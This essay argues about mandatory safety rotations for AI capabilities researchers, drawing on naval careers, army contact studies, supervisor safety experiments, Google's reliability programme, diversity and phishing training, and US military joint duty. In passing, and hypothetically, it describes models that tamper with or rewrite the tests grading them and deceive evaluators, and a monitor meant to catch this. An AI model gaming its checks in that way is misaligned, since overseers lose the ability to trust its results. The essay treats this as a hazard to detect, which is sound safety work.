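GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimates that 65% of surface warfare officers believe specialised careers would best prepare them for their duties, while 16% favour a generalist career. For their own careers, about 37% preferred a specialised path that did not lead to commanding a ship, 30% a specialised path that did, and 18% the existing path. About 42% thought the existing path was only slightly effective, or not effective at all, at producing experienced commanders.

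Of the 858 officers GAO surveyed, 351 replied, and dissatisfied officers may have been more likely to do so. The survey also measured opinion, and officers can be wrong about what would make them better at their jobs. Still, differences in who replied would not easily explain a four-to-one ratio.

Other services mostly agree with these officers. The French, Italian and British navies and the US Coast Guard divide their officers between operations and engineering for their whole careers. Japan, South Korea and the US submarine force rotate junior officers first and have them specialise later. None of the services GAO chose for comparison keeps its officers as generalists throughout their careers.

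The Navy favors broad training because a captain has to know how to drive the ship, fight it and lead its crew. It worries that specialists would be less prepared for this and that departments might communicate less well, but GAO found that the Navy had done no analysis to support these worries. Captains in the Italian and British navies never serve in the engineering department. To make up for this, the navies give them a course on engineering and damage control and work on communication between the captain and the chief engineer. If a course is enough for the captain of a warship, it might also be enough for a capabilities researcher who only needs to understand what the safety team tells her.

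Nuclear-trained surface warfare officers alternate between two quite different jobs, so their careers resemble a repeating safety rotation more than the ordinary generalist career does. They take 13 months of extra schooling and then switch between conventional ships and the reactors of aircraft carriers. By the time they are due to command a ship, they have on average less than half their peers' experience on surface ships. One told GAO that "you do not retain the skills and proficiency you develop" and that officers have to relearn each specialty every couple of years. Another had spent 36 months of a 25-year career in charge of driving or fighting a ship.

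The best evidence on the other side concerns these same officers. At GAO's urging, the Navy compared promotion rates, training, test scores and ship-handling, and in June 2023 it decided to keep the arrangement. GAO accepted this as an informed decision. The Navy was judging its own policy, but it used measures of performance, which are stronger evidence than opinions. Capable people may be able to alternate between two demanding jobs and do both well enough, even if they feel they are always catching up.

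The Navy has been slower to decide about the rest. A task force reported on specialisation in December 2022, and in May 2023 the Navy was considering a pilot. By December 2024 it had not updated GAO further. *No Time to Specialize*, an article from the maritime security centre CIMSEC, argues that the Navy could have absorbed such a change in 2020 but that the threat from China now makes it a bad idea. This objection is about disruption, so it would hold even if specialists were better officers. CIMSEC's *The Surface Warfare Officer Career Path* defends the present system as generally successful but also calls for a more robust training programme for engineer officers.

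The Navy's experience also shows that time in a post is a poor measure of practice. From January to March 2020, the destroyer USS Mustin carried an average of 18 trainee surface warfare officers but needed six, and the cruiser USS Monterey carried 21 but needed eight. Officers told GAO that too many of them were competing for time on the bridge. Some of the competition came from officers who would later leave for other careers. About 60 new officers a year had a guaranteed option to transfer, and roughly 90% used it. If a lab sent 20 researchers at once to a safety team with work for six, each would get much less than 520 hours of useful practice.

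After the collisions, the Navy lengthened an officer's first assignment at sea from 24 months to 30 because officers had not had enough time to become good at one part of the job. By comparison, three months looks very short for learning to judge whether a model is safe to release. It looks less inadequate for the other two skills, because a lab would not ask its researcher to run the safety team and she would keep her own specialty, whereas the Navy expects its officers to be proficient in everything.

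### Short fellowships in AI safety

The closest parallel within AI is the short safety fellowship. The research training programme MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme bring people into AI safety for three to six months, about as long as a stint might last. Fellows work on research projects under experienced mentors. A good paper from one of these projects is evidence that a newcomer can help produce safety research in that time.

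The work a fellow does after a short fellowship, on a question of her own and without the mentor, is better evidence that she has become a safety researcher than a paper she wrote during it. If the mentor chose the question, spotted the flaw in the first experiment and knew which earlier work to check, the paper depended heavily on skills that the fellow may not have acquired.

Fellows are also volunteers selected by the programmes, so selection could explain some of what they achieve. But the comparison may be unfair to rotation in one respect, because a capabilities researcher already knows the lab's code and has experience with large training runs that many fellows lack. She might be useful within days on a project that would take a fellow weeks to set up.

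Research output is also the wrong measure for two of the three skills. A fellow can write an excellent paper on how models deceive their evaluators without having to decide whether to stop a run that her colleagues want to continue. A fellow who takes a job in AI safety also keeps practising what she learned, while a rotated researcher returns to tuning training runs. By the researcher's next stint, a few years later, the models and the tools for testing them will have changed, and she may have to relearn much of the work.

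## Whether attitudes change, last and spread

The second premise holds only if a researcher changes her mind during the stint, keeps her new view after she returns, and passes it on to colleagues who never served. A researcher who forgets how to run an evaluation can look it up, but she has no reason to if she has stopped worrying about what her training runs might produce.

The closest experiment on the first two steps comes from the Norwegian army and concerns men's attitudes to women. That subject is very different from AI safety, but the army did roughly what a lab would do. It put men in close contact with women, whom some of the men had doubts about, for eight weeks and then moved them on.

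### Mixed squads in the Norwegian army

In 2014, three battalions agreed to assign recruits to squads at random for boot camp. A squad usually had six members, who trained together by day and shared a room at night. *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth, 2021) followed 781 men and 119 women in 153 rooms, 57 of which had at least one woman. Because the men did not choose their roommates, a selection effect cannot explain the results.

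By the end of boot camp, 52% of men from all-male squads disagreed that single-sex teams perform better. The share was about 14 percentage points higher among men who had lived and trained with women. These men were also 8 points more likely to say that men and women should share housework equally. On the three attitudes surveyed, contact closed 31% to 46% of the gap between men's and women's views. Behaviour also changed. Recruits have some say in which army job they get, and men from mixed squads went on to jobs in which about 12% of the soldiers were women, compared with 10% for the other men.

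On team performance, men in all-male squads turned against mixed teams by 11 points during boot camp, while men in mixed squads more or less kept the views they had arrived with. Something similar could happen at a lab. If three months of rushing towards a release made capabilities researchers more dismissive of safety, a colleague who spent those months on the safety team might return with the same views as before and still be more careful than everyone around her. A lab that surveyed only its rotating researchers would then wrongly conclude that the rotation had no effect.

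The change was also narrow. Living with female recruits did not change men's views on whether women make good leaders at higher levels of command, where most of the leaders they saw were men. By analogy, a researcher might come to respect the evaluators she worked with but be no more supportive of the head of safety's right to delay a launch.

### Six months after the squads split up

After boot camp, the army put the men into new squads. Squad members no longer had to share a room, they trained together less, and they could leave the base in the evenings. When the army surveyed them six months later, the two groups no longer differed. Support for mixed teams had fallen by another 11 points among men from all-male squads, and by more among men from mixed squads.

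The men's choices after leaving the army fit this. Using national registers, Dahl and colleagues found that men from mixed squads were not significantly more likely to enter fields of study, occupations or workplaces with more women. The estimated differences ranged from −0.3 to 2.6 points.

About half the answers were missing by the six-month survey, so a modest lasting effect could have gone undetected. Dahl and colleagues also warn against concluding that contact never has lasting effects. The eight weeks of close contact were short compared with the ten months of service that followed, and they think equally close contact throughout might have made a lasting difference. They cite work by Carrell, Hoekstra and West in which exposure to black students in a military setting made people more likely to room with a black student the following year.

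A researcher returning from a safety stint would be in much the same position as these recruits. After three months with colleagues who talk about how models fail, she goes back to colleagues who talk about how to make the next model better, and she may not rotate again for years. If her new attitude depended on the people around her, she could lose it within six months.

Knowledge gained on safety duty may last longer than a change in attitude. Medical students who took patient safety courses still knew more when researchers tested them again later. Similarly, a capabilities researcher will probably remember for years that a certain kind of model rewrites its own tests. It is less certain that she will still think this problem justifies a week's delay. Regular meetings with her former safety colleagues might do more to preserve that judgement than a fourth month of safety duty, since the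 recruits lost this kind of contact after boot camp.

### What supervisors say every day

The third step is for the change to spread, and most of the evidence on this is about supervisors. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that a company's overall safety climate affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own work group. Groups within the same company differed because supervisors had discretion over how to carry out formal procedures. If AI labs are similar, the effect of a rotation announced by the chief executive will depend mostly on how much each team's lead supports it.

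In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), Zohar repeatedly interviewed workers about how often their supervisors interacted with them about safety, and gave the supervisors weekly feedback. The supervisors' own managers saw the same information and used it to signal that safety was a priority. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) presents three interventions aimed at how supervisors monitor and reward safety.

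The most informative experiment changed only what supervisors said. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, Zohar and Polachek (2014) studied 364 workers in 26 teams at a factory that built sections of large metal structures. Interviewers rang workers' mobile phones at random times and asked how much their supervisor had seemed to care about safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation. In slides on the project, Zohar (2014) gives "Take a break if you're tired" as an example of a safety message. Telling someone a job has to be finished on time is a speed message.

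A random half of the supervisors then saw their team's answers as a bar chart, in two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. Graduate students with about an hour's training ran the sessions. Each supervisor had to set his own target for each bar, and the students gave no advice on what to aim for. The other half got no feedback until the study ended. The second round of surveys and safety audits took place about seven months after the first.

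| Measure | Scale | Teams whose supervisor got feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | 1 to 5 | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Safe behaviour, as workers reported it | 1 to 5 | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload, as workers felt it | 1 to 5 | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Outside safety audit | 1 to 10 | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

Some of the rise in safety climate was to be expected, because the questionnaire asked workers about their supervisor's behavior (whether he insisted on protective equipment, for example), and the experiment changed that behavior. The audits are better evidence, because two outside consultants carried them out without knowing which group each team was in. They found that hazards under the teams' own control had become better guarded. The workers had received no training. They behaved differently because their supervisor had started talking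 differently, a change that took about an hour of his time in meetings.

Workers noticed much less emphasis on speed after the feedback, and Zohar and Polachek did not measure output, so the factory may have become safer by producing less. Some of their published averages for teamwork messages are below the lowest possible score, which is a reason not to rely on the message ratings. They planned to return after a year but had to cancel when the company changed hands. Their only evidence that the effect lasted for some participants came from casual conversations.

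Supervisors may also stand out in the research because researchers have studied them most. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, point out that earlier experiments concentrated on how supervisors deal with their staff. Their own field experiment, in health care, used "safety agents" and activities at several levels of the organisation, and both safety climate and behaviour improved significantly. A returning researcher could perhaps serve as a safety agent if her lab gave her the role. But the programme had several parts, so it is hard to say how much the agents achieved by themselves.

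Neither experiment sent ordinary workers to another department and then surveyed the colleagues they rejoined, as a test of rotation would need to. This evidence suggests that bosses influence culture more reliably than returning workers do, but only the influence of bosses has been tested thoroughly.

### When managers ask about problems and don't fix them

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested whether it helps for senior managers to take more interest in safety at American hospitals, and the result was discouraging. They randomly chose hospitals to run an 18-month programme in which executives, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, spent 30 minutes to two hours watching work on a ward. The executives also held open meetings with staff about safety, then met the ward's managers to decide which problems to tackle.

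On average, the programme worsened nurses' ratings of how much quality and safety were improving. On a five-point scale, the change in ratings was 0.17 points lower in the 56 work areas that received the programme than in similar areas of other hospitals. Executives did visit 91% of the areas at least once, and the average area reported 19 problems and took action on 11.

Tucker and Singer suspect that the harm came from asking staff for their concerns and then not doing enough about them. Nurses on one ward complained that the medication room was too small for two people. Managers moved it to a larger room, and the ward's ratings rose sharply. In one emergency department, the manager spent a whole meeting getting staff to rank their problems and left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its ratings fell by almost a third. A safety officer at another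 hospital said that when awareness rises and nothing gets resolved, "it becomes a bone of contention".

Ratings improved more where senior managers took responsibility for getting problems resolved, and where more of the solved problems were easy ones. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because Tucker and Singer did not assign either practice at random, and the one about easy problems is based on only 24 work areas. The hospitals refused to share their incident records, so the study measured what nurses thought about safety, not how many patients came to harm.

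A rotation could backfire in the same way. When a lab sends a researcher to learn what goes wrong, she and the people she talks to have some reason to expect the lab to act. If she reports ten problems and the lab fixes none of them, her team may end up more cynical about safety than if she had not done the rotation.

### The argument that researchers have to believe in the danger

There is a case for working on capabilities researchers' attitudes as well as managers', even if managers have so much influence. Before training or running each more capable model, a careful lab would have to ask whether it was safe to go ahead, and be willing to stop for as long as it took to find out. Leaders can commit to this, but they depend on their best capabilities researchers to make it work.

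One reason is that the warning signs may be subtle as well as inconvenient, so the people closest to the model have to be looking for them. Another is that researchers who think the danger is imaginary will treat safeguards as an obstacle and find ways around them, especially if they have already put up with testing rules that achieved nothing. And if the lab does stop training, they can resign. A leading AI researcher can take what she knows to a rival that is still training, whereas a welder who dislikes his supervisor's new interest in safety can't do much about it. The factory experiments don't address the problem of researchers leaving, and changing how managers talk can't solve it.

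Even if all this is right, it shows only that a lab needs its researchers to believe in the danger. A three-month rotation may not produce a lasting belief, and the Norwegian results suggest that it could fade within months. The case for rotation is strongest for researchers who lead teams. They set priorities for other people every day, which makes them supervisors in Zohar's sense. A team lead who came back convinced could change how a whole team works, while a junior researcher might change only her own habits. However, team leads are also the hardest for a lab to spare.

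### The objection that nobody can install a culture

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, compare AI development with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In their view, safety culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and no single element of it reduces risk by a predictable amount. They warn that it "is not an instrument to be deployed", and say engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that someone can install.

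They think culture permits people to act safely but does not ensure that they do. For example, it may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. A lab that adds a rotation while promoting people for fast releases has not made that decision.

Contrary to this objection, organisations do change their cultures on purpose, at least a little. Kroll and colleagues recommend a number of practices, and they accept that some team training can substantially improve safety by helping staff get past rigid hierarchies. The factory supervisors changed their teams' safety climate within months by changing what workers expected the boss to reward, but a rotation doesn't change those expectations unless managers change too. The objection therefore seems right about rotation on its own,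 but too strong if it means that nothing a lab does deliberately will help.

One of their points favours rotation. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or when the others saw it as a procedure. A researcher who comes back from safety duty worried about a training run means what she says, and her colleagues know that she understands their work, so they would find her harder to dismiss than someone assigned to object.

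### A worried researcher who can't delay the run

Suppose a capabilities researcher returns from safety duty in June, and her team plans to start a large reinforcement learning run on Monday. During that duty, she saw a smaller model from the same family tamper with the tests that graded it. The monitor that would catch this in the larger model isn't ready, so she asks for a two-week delay. Her team lead listens, says the delay would make them miss the release date, and starts the run as planned.

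Some things have improved. She has learned to save extra copies of the model as it trains, read some of its outputs each morning and call an evaluator she knows if something looks wrong. She can do all of this without asking permission. If the model does tamper with its tests, the team may find out on the second day instead of the twentieth. Her lead may also watch the run more closely because she raised the risk.

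But the monitor is still missing, and her presence won't prevent anything that goes wrong before somebody looks at the outputs. The lab also still decides when to start a run in the same way, so the next person with a warning will face the same release date. Kroll and colleagues write that being allowed to raise a concern "is not the same as avoiding the outcome". Before the Challenger launch, a few engineers warned repeatedly that cold weather raised the risk of failure. They understood the rockets far better than she could understand AI safety after three months, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from controlling the decision.

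Attitudes could also get worse. If the run ends without an incident, her lead has some evidence that her warnings are safe to ignore, and she has some evidence that she worries too much. After three uneventful runs, she may stop asking for delays. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a degraded state as normal because it has not yet caused visible harm.

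She may also be wrong. A short stint can teach her to spot a hazard, but probably not to judge whether a model is safe enough to train, so giving every returning researcher a veto would be a mistake. Kroll and colleagues think what matters is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue the point each time. A lab could apply this in a limited way by holding the run until someone with authority outside her team has answered her in writing. OpenAI's paging rule already works somewhat like this for automated alerts. If her concern were groundless, the lab would lose perhaps a day of training.

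## What making it compulsory does

The third premise is that researchers gain as much from a compulsory stint as from a voluntary one. The software industry's closest equivalent to a safety rotation, Google's Mission Control programme, is voluntary.

### Google's Mission Control

Google employs site reliability engineers to keep its services running. Product developers get credit mainly for launching features, and a launch can break a service, so the two groups' goals conflict, much as those of a safety team and capabilities researchers can. In Google's Mission Control program, a product developer joins a reliability team for about six months. Newson (2016) says in *Adventures in SRE-land* that the aim is to have more engineers who understand what it takes to build and run a highly reliable service at Google's scale.

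In Container Solutions' interview *Jennifer Mace on How Google Does SRE*, Mace, a Google reliability engineer, says that any developer can join a reliability team temporarily with their manager's permission. These developers go on call and do the same job as the rest of the team, then return to their old team or transfer to reliability work permanently. Mace thinks those who return design new features with reliability in mind from the start, though she gives no figures.

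Newson went through the programme himself. In May 2016 he joined the team that looks after Compute Engine, Google's service for renting out computing power. He was still training to go on call about two months later, when he recorded Google Cloud Platform Podcast's *Site Reliability Engineering with Paul Newson*. He had helped plan the opening of a new group of data centres, mostly by writing down what his colleagues knew, and the engineers on call carried out the plan. Later he shadowed colleagues, served as backup and spent several weeks as the first person to answer the pager. By the time of the podcast's *SRE II with Paul Newson*, his six months had become eight, and he still had projects to finish. He then returned to his old job, explaining Google's products to outside developers. If an experienced engineer who wanted to be there needed months before he could take a shift, a reluctant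 researcher with only three months might never get that far.

Google makes reliability work in general voluntary. High Scalability's *How Does Google do Planet-Scale Engineering for a Planet-Scale Infrastructure?*, notes on a 2016 talk by a Google director, describes the company's reliability engineers as "a volunteer army". They can move to another reliability team, or to product development, at any time.

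This freedom also puts pressure on developers. In Google's *In Conversation*, Ben Treynor Sloss, who built up the reliability organisation, says he warns them that if they build a system that is horrible to run, his engineers will leave and the developers will have to run it. A safety team staffed through compulsory rotation would have no similar warning that it was badly run, because researchers would keep arriving however badly it used their time.

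Google expects some reliability work even from developers who never join Mission Control. Mace says her colleagues slightly prefer to take on a service after its developers have run it for a while. Google's *SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter of its reliability handbook, recommends that developers keep handling a small share of incidents after the handover so they don't lose perspective. But this work is closer to on-call duty than to a rotation, and it concerns only the developers' own product.

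### Why half of the volunteers is not half of everyone

About half of the engineers who complete Mission Control choose to stay in reliability work, according to Newson. The figure comes from Google and dates from 2016, with no count of the people it covers. Google does not seem to have published a newer one. Mace said the programme was still running when she spoke, not long before May 2023, but did not say how many people stayed.

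Even a current figure would describe only volunteers. Newson had been curious about reliability work for years and had nearly joined Mission Control once already. He said that some developers arrive afraid that being on call will take over their lives and then find that it doesn't, so the programme probably changes some minds, though only among developers interested enough to apply.

Suppose a lab has 100 capabilities researchers, 20 of whom would volunteer for a safety rotation. If half of the volunteers and 5% of the other 80 would want to stay on the safety team afterwards, a voluntary rotation would keep 10 of 20 people (50%), while a mandatory one would keep 14 of 100 (14%). The rotation is the same in both cases, so the difference is a selection effect.

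The four extra recruits would also take a lot of researcher time. If each stint lasts three months, the lab spends six months of researcher time for every volunteer who stays and five years for every conscript who stays.

These numbers are invented, and a safety rotation is supposed to send researchers back to their old jobs. But the same reasoning applies to results a lab would care about more, such as how many returning researchers report a suspicious training run a year later. If half the volunteers in a trial rotation do this, the lab should expect a lower share among researchers who are required to rotate.

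Selection can also work the other way. Volunteers who were already careful have less room to improve, so a stint might change sceptics more. And if the researchers who most enjoy safety work stay with the safety team, those who return to their old teams will be the ones who liked it least. A lab that wants new attitudes to spread may need to persuade some of the most enthusiastic researchers to go back.

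### Resentment and mandatory diversity training

The example assumes that being drafted does not itself change how a researcher responds. Research on diversity training suggests that it can. In *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity?*, Kalev and Dobbin studied 805 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They took the race and sex of managers from employers' annual reports to the government, and interviewed personnel managers to find out which workplaces had introduced training and when. They then compared each workplace with its own past, allowing for general trends and other changes such as growth. About 30% of the workplaces trained their managers in diversity, and four fifths of those made the training compulsory.

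After compulsory training, the shares of black women and Asian American women among managers fell, and no other group's share changed significantly. After voluntary training, the shares of black men, Hispanic men, and Asian American men and women rose.

Harvard Business Review's *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016), by the same two sociologists, reports that five years after an employer introduced compulsory training, the share of black women in management had fallen by 9% on average, while voluntary training led to increases of 9% to 13% for several groups. These percentages are relative to very small shares. Black women held 1.8% of management jobs in the average workplace in 2002, so a 9% fall would remove fewer than two managers in every thousand.

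Kalev and Dobbin's explanation is that people who choose a course come to think of its goal as their own, while people ordered to attend feel controlled and resist. They cite a 1954 study of a company that made gypsum board, where rules meant to reduce absenteeism caused it to rise sharply. If they are right, a draft would undermine the commitment of even the 20 researchers who would have volunteered, since they could no longer tell themselves that they went because they cared.

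Kalev and Dobbin measured whole workplaces, including managers who skipped the training, so keen managers signing up cannot fully explain the gains from voluntary training. But employers were not randomly assigned to one kind of training, and a company that can fill a voluntary course may already have managers who want change. Kalev and Dobbin looked for signs that the changes had started before the training did, and found them in only a few cases. Their result for voluntary training still depends on only about 50 workplaces.

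Compulsory training did not always cause a backlash. In workplaces with federal contracts, which oblige employers to prevent discrimination, it harmed no group and helped Hispanic and Asian American men. Kalev and Dobbin think managers there saw the training as a way to keep an important client. Government inspections and discrimination lawsuits, which threaten employers with punishment, made no such difference to its results.

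Compulsory courses that taught only cultural understanding led to gains for four groups, while those that covered any discrimination law produced losses and no gains for women or minorities. Managers seem to have objected to compulsion mainly when the course looked like protection against lawsuits.

A lab could make a similar mistake by telling researchers they have to rotate because a regulator wants evidence of a healthy risk culture. Researchers might respond better if the safety team said it needed help finding out why models were tampering with their tests.

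It is hard to judge how far any of this applies to a safety rotation. A diversity course asks managers to listen, and perhaps to consider their own prejudices, while a stint gives a researcher a technical job that needs doing. That should cause less resentment. But three months away from her own project is a much bigger imposition than a course. Kalev and Dobbin also found that mentoring programmes and diversity task forces did considerably more good than even the best training. These give people something to do about the problem, so they resemble a stint more closely than a course does.

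The Norwegian army's mixed squads are also encouraging, because the men's attitudes improved for a while even though they hadn't chosen their roommates. But recruits expect orders, and they can't leave for a competitor as researchers can.

### Minimal effort and required phishing training

Researchers required to do safety duty can waste it without resenting it, simply by doing as little as possible. The best data on this come from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a study of training against phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link. Over eight months, UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly divided into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked was taken straight to a training page, while in the fifth they saw only an error message.

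The trained groups clicked on later emails 1.7 percentage points less often on average. That average includes people who never clicked and so never saw any training, so the effect on those who did see it was probably larger. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. A message about Outlook passwords fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

Most employees barely looked at the training. Depending on the format, they closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions. More than three quarters of sessions lasted under a minute, and employees completed only 24% of them. In laboratory experiments, volunteers often spent several minutes on similar material, and in one they spent 15. Ho and colleagues think this difference helps explain why earlier studies found much larger benefits. As with Mission Control, results from willing participants poorly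 predicted what everyone else would do.

Employees could close those pages, but the hospital system also required everyone to take a yearly security course and tracked who had taken it. On average, about 84% were up to date. Those who had completed the course in the past month clicked on fake emails about as often as those who were overdue.

This comparison was not randomised, and it would miss any benefit that lasted for years. But it illustrates how a requirement can end up covering only what an employer can record, a complaint that critics also make about joint duty in the US military. The hospital could easily count completed courses, but completing one did not necessarily make an employee more careful. A lab with mandatory safety duty could likewise report that every capabilities researcher had served three months without knowing whether any had become more careful.

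One result is more favourable to training. Among employees given interactive exercises, those who finished one were 19% less likely to click later than those who didn't. The exercises may have taught them something, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because people who finished a page of plain text showed no such improvement. However, finishing an exercise meant answering every question, which probably put off more half-hearted employees than the plain text did. Ho and colleagues accept that the employees who didn't finish might not benefit even if their employer could get them to.

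The hospital's experience seems to be common. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney asked three cybersecurity experts why many phishing programmes fail to change behaviour.

Unlike people who close a web page within seconds, a researcher on a safety stint would have a supervisor and colleagues who would notice if she produced nothing, though she could still do just enough to avoid complaints.

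In the Container Solutions interview, Mace says she expects developers who are forced to go on call without any reliability engineers to do the minimum and move on, because the company still rewards them for features. She was defending her own profession and talking about on-call duty, but the incentive would be similar for a researcher on a mandatory safety rotation. A researcher whose next promotion depends on making models more capable has little reason to do more safety work than their supervisor insists on.

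### What a draft can do that volunteering can't

The best argument for compulsion is that it reaches people who would never volunteer. In the example above, the 80 researchers who stay away probably include almost everyone who thinks the dangers are imaginary, and one of them may be in charge of the training run that goes wrong. Kalev and Dobbin cite research showing that voluntary diversity training attracts people who are already committed and misses the sceptics. After the oil company Texaco settled a race discrimination case, a court-appointed task force recommended compulsory training for supervisors for this reason. Kalev and Dobbin think the company should ignore that advice, because their own results suggest that compelling sceptics to attend can make matters worse.

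Making people attend training does not guarantee that they improve. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an organisation required employees who had failed at least five phishing tests to take an intensive course. These employees still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards, but this is weak evidence against the course because they had started out much worse and might have failed even more often without it.

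Compulsory rotation can also overrule managers. Under Mission Control, which is voluntary, a manager whose team is behind schedule may refuse to let a developer take part. Google has not said how often this happens. At an AI lab, teams rushing towards a release may most need somebody trained to notice trouble, but a voluntary scheme would probably take the fewest people from them.

Another argument is that compulsion removes the career penalty for volunteering. A capabilities researcher who spends three months on safety work has three months less progress to show at her next review, and her manager may decide she is less ambitious than her colleagues. If everyone has to go, nobody falls behind by going. This matters more when the posting is unpopular, which is one reason some police forces draft officers into internal affairs, the unit that investigates other officers.

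But a lab could remove the penalty without making safety duty compulsory, by checking whether volunteers who return from safety work are promoted as often as comparable colleagues and correcting any shortfall. In his Google interview, Treynor Sloss says the company compares reliability engineers' promotion rates with those of other engineers at each level and finds no statistical difference. He adds that software engineers are free to leave reliability work but generally don't. This is Google's account of its own practice, and it concerns permanent staff, not developers on a six-month posting.

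Compulsion might also make safety work seem a normal part of the job. If the lab's best-known researchers have to serve, junior colleagues have less reason to think that safety work is for people who lack better options. Kalev and Dobbin cite research suggesting that executives set an example in compulsory courses because everyone takes part. They also mention a survey in which personnel executives rated compulsory training as more effective, but those executives' own departments run this kind of programme.

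This benefit depends on the lab making very few exceptions. Managers will want to postpone the stints of their most senior researchers. If the lab requires junior staff to serve but keeps excusing senior researchers, everyone will see that it gives safety work to the people it can spare.

### Whether compulsion is useless when people don't care

A broader argument against relying on any requirement is that audits and standards help people who care about safety, but most safety measures turn into box-ticking among people who don't. Fraudulent companies have had auditors, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Indifferent researchers would likewise find ways around mandatory rotation. Indifference may be especially hard to cure in AI because most of the risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people outside the lab. Researchers who ignore a warning may therefore never see any harm,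 unlike pilots, who may die in the crash.

This argument is convincing when the lab's leaders are the ones who don't care. They would treat the rotation as a formality, and researchers would probably notice within days that nobody wanted their findings. Compulsion would then be nearly useless, and it could do harm if a regulator took a long list of completed rotations as evidence that the lab was careful.

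The argument is weaker when the leaders are serious and only the researcher is indifferent. The safety team can give her real work and check it. If she builds a test for cheating, her colleagues can run it on a model known to cheat to see whether it works. The lab can therefore get some of the benefit even if she stays indifferent.

A researcher assigned to mandatory safety duty may also change her mind about safety. If researchers are indifferent partly because they rarely see anything go wrong, three months of investigating failures would give them some of the experience they lack, which an audit or a written standard wouldn't. Mandatory duty may be the only way to give this experience to people who would never seek it out.

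Compulsion seems like it can do some good but isn't enough on its own, and how much it achieves probably depends on whether researchers believe the lab wants the work done. The best evidence for this comes from the federal contractors, where compulsory training did better when managers could see why their employer needed it. But none of these studies compared professionals required to do months of safety work with volunteers, so a lab that makes its rotation compulsory would be guessing how much of the benefit would remain.

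## Tying promotion to the duty: joint assignments in the US military

Since 1986, officers in the US armed forces have had little chance of becoming a general or admiral without spending time working outside their own service. Congress imposed this requirement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act, partly to make the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps cooperate. The requirement is probably the best-documented example of compulsory rotation meant to change a culture, and people still disagree about whether it worked.

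### Why officers avoided joint posts

A joint post is a job in an organisation that works across the military services, such as the Joint Staff in Washington or a regional command that controls ships, aircraft and troops together. Before 1986, these posts did little to advance an officer's career. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002), each service taught its officers its own way of fighting, gave the most talented its key jobs and promoted them to lead the service. This worked well enough when one service could handle an operation alone.

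This arrangement worked less well when the services had to fight together. Eliason (2026), in *Executive Summary*, a column for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, recalls the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980. Critics asked how well units from different services could operate together. General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, campaigned for reform despite opposition from several service chiefs, and continued after he retired in 1982.

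Officers had good reason to avoid joint work. *An analysis of Naval officers serving on joint duty* (Kovach, 1996) quotes Richard White, a congressman who had investigated the problem. White said in 1982 that officers in some services saw a job with the Joint Chiefs as "sort of a way station" that held back their careers, and that the services often kept their best people for themselves. Archie Barrett, who helped draft the Act, thought the services had no interest in building a joint staff as talented as their own.

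Strong officers avoided joint posts, so weaker officers filled them, which gave strong officers another reason to stay away. A safety team could also get a reputation for weaker staff if managers sent it the researchers they could most easily spare.

### How the Act made joint duty count

Congress had to define which jobs counted as joint, because otherwise the services could have counted almost any job. It told the Secretary of Defense to publish a list that excluded training courses and jobs within an officer's own service. The first list, in 1988, had about 8,300 posts. The Navy had previously regarded about 3,500 of its mid-ranking posts as joint, but only about 1,740 Navy posts made the list.

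The Act then required officers to complete a full joint tour before becoming generals or admirals. It also set minimum tour lengths so that a brief assignment could not qualify them.

Officers also had to study in a two-part course that the Pentagon set up. The first part covered joint subjects at one of the services' own colleges and took an academic year, or several years part-time. The second part lasted at least three months and brought officers from different services together, usually at the Joint Forces Staff College in Virginia. Officers who completed both the schooling and a joint tour could become joint specialists. Congress reserved at least 1,000 critical posts for these specialists, a minimum later reduced to 800.

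To stop the services from sending their weakest people to joint posts, Congress set targets for promotion rates. It expected officers who had served on the Joint Staff to be promoted at least as often as those who had served at their own service's headquarters. The same target applied to joint specialists. Officers in other joint posts were expected to be promoted at least as often as the average for their service.

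Suppose the Army promotes 60% of the majors it considers in a given year, and 100 of the majors it considers have served in ordinary joint posts. To meet the target, it has to promote at least 60 of those 100. If it sent its weakest majors to joint posts, it must either promote them ahead of better officers or report to Congress that it missed the target. The easiest way to avoid that choice is to send good officers.

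The Act let the Secretary of Defense waive the joint tour for technical specialists, for professionals such as doctors and chaplains, for officers already well into a long joint posting, and for those with enough joint experience from before 1987. He could also waive it when a promotion was necessary for "the good of the service", a condition broad enough to cover almost any officer.

### From three and a half years to 22 months

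The original rules required mid-ranking officers to spend three and a half years in a joint post, and generals and admirals to spend three. According to GAO's *Military Personnel* (1988), the Pentagon soon proposed cutting these periods to three years and two years. It argued that officers' careers were already crowded, and that shorter tours would give it more candidates and let more officers gain joint experience.

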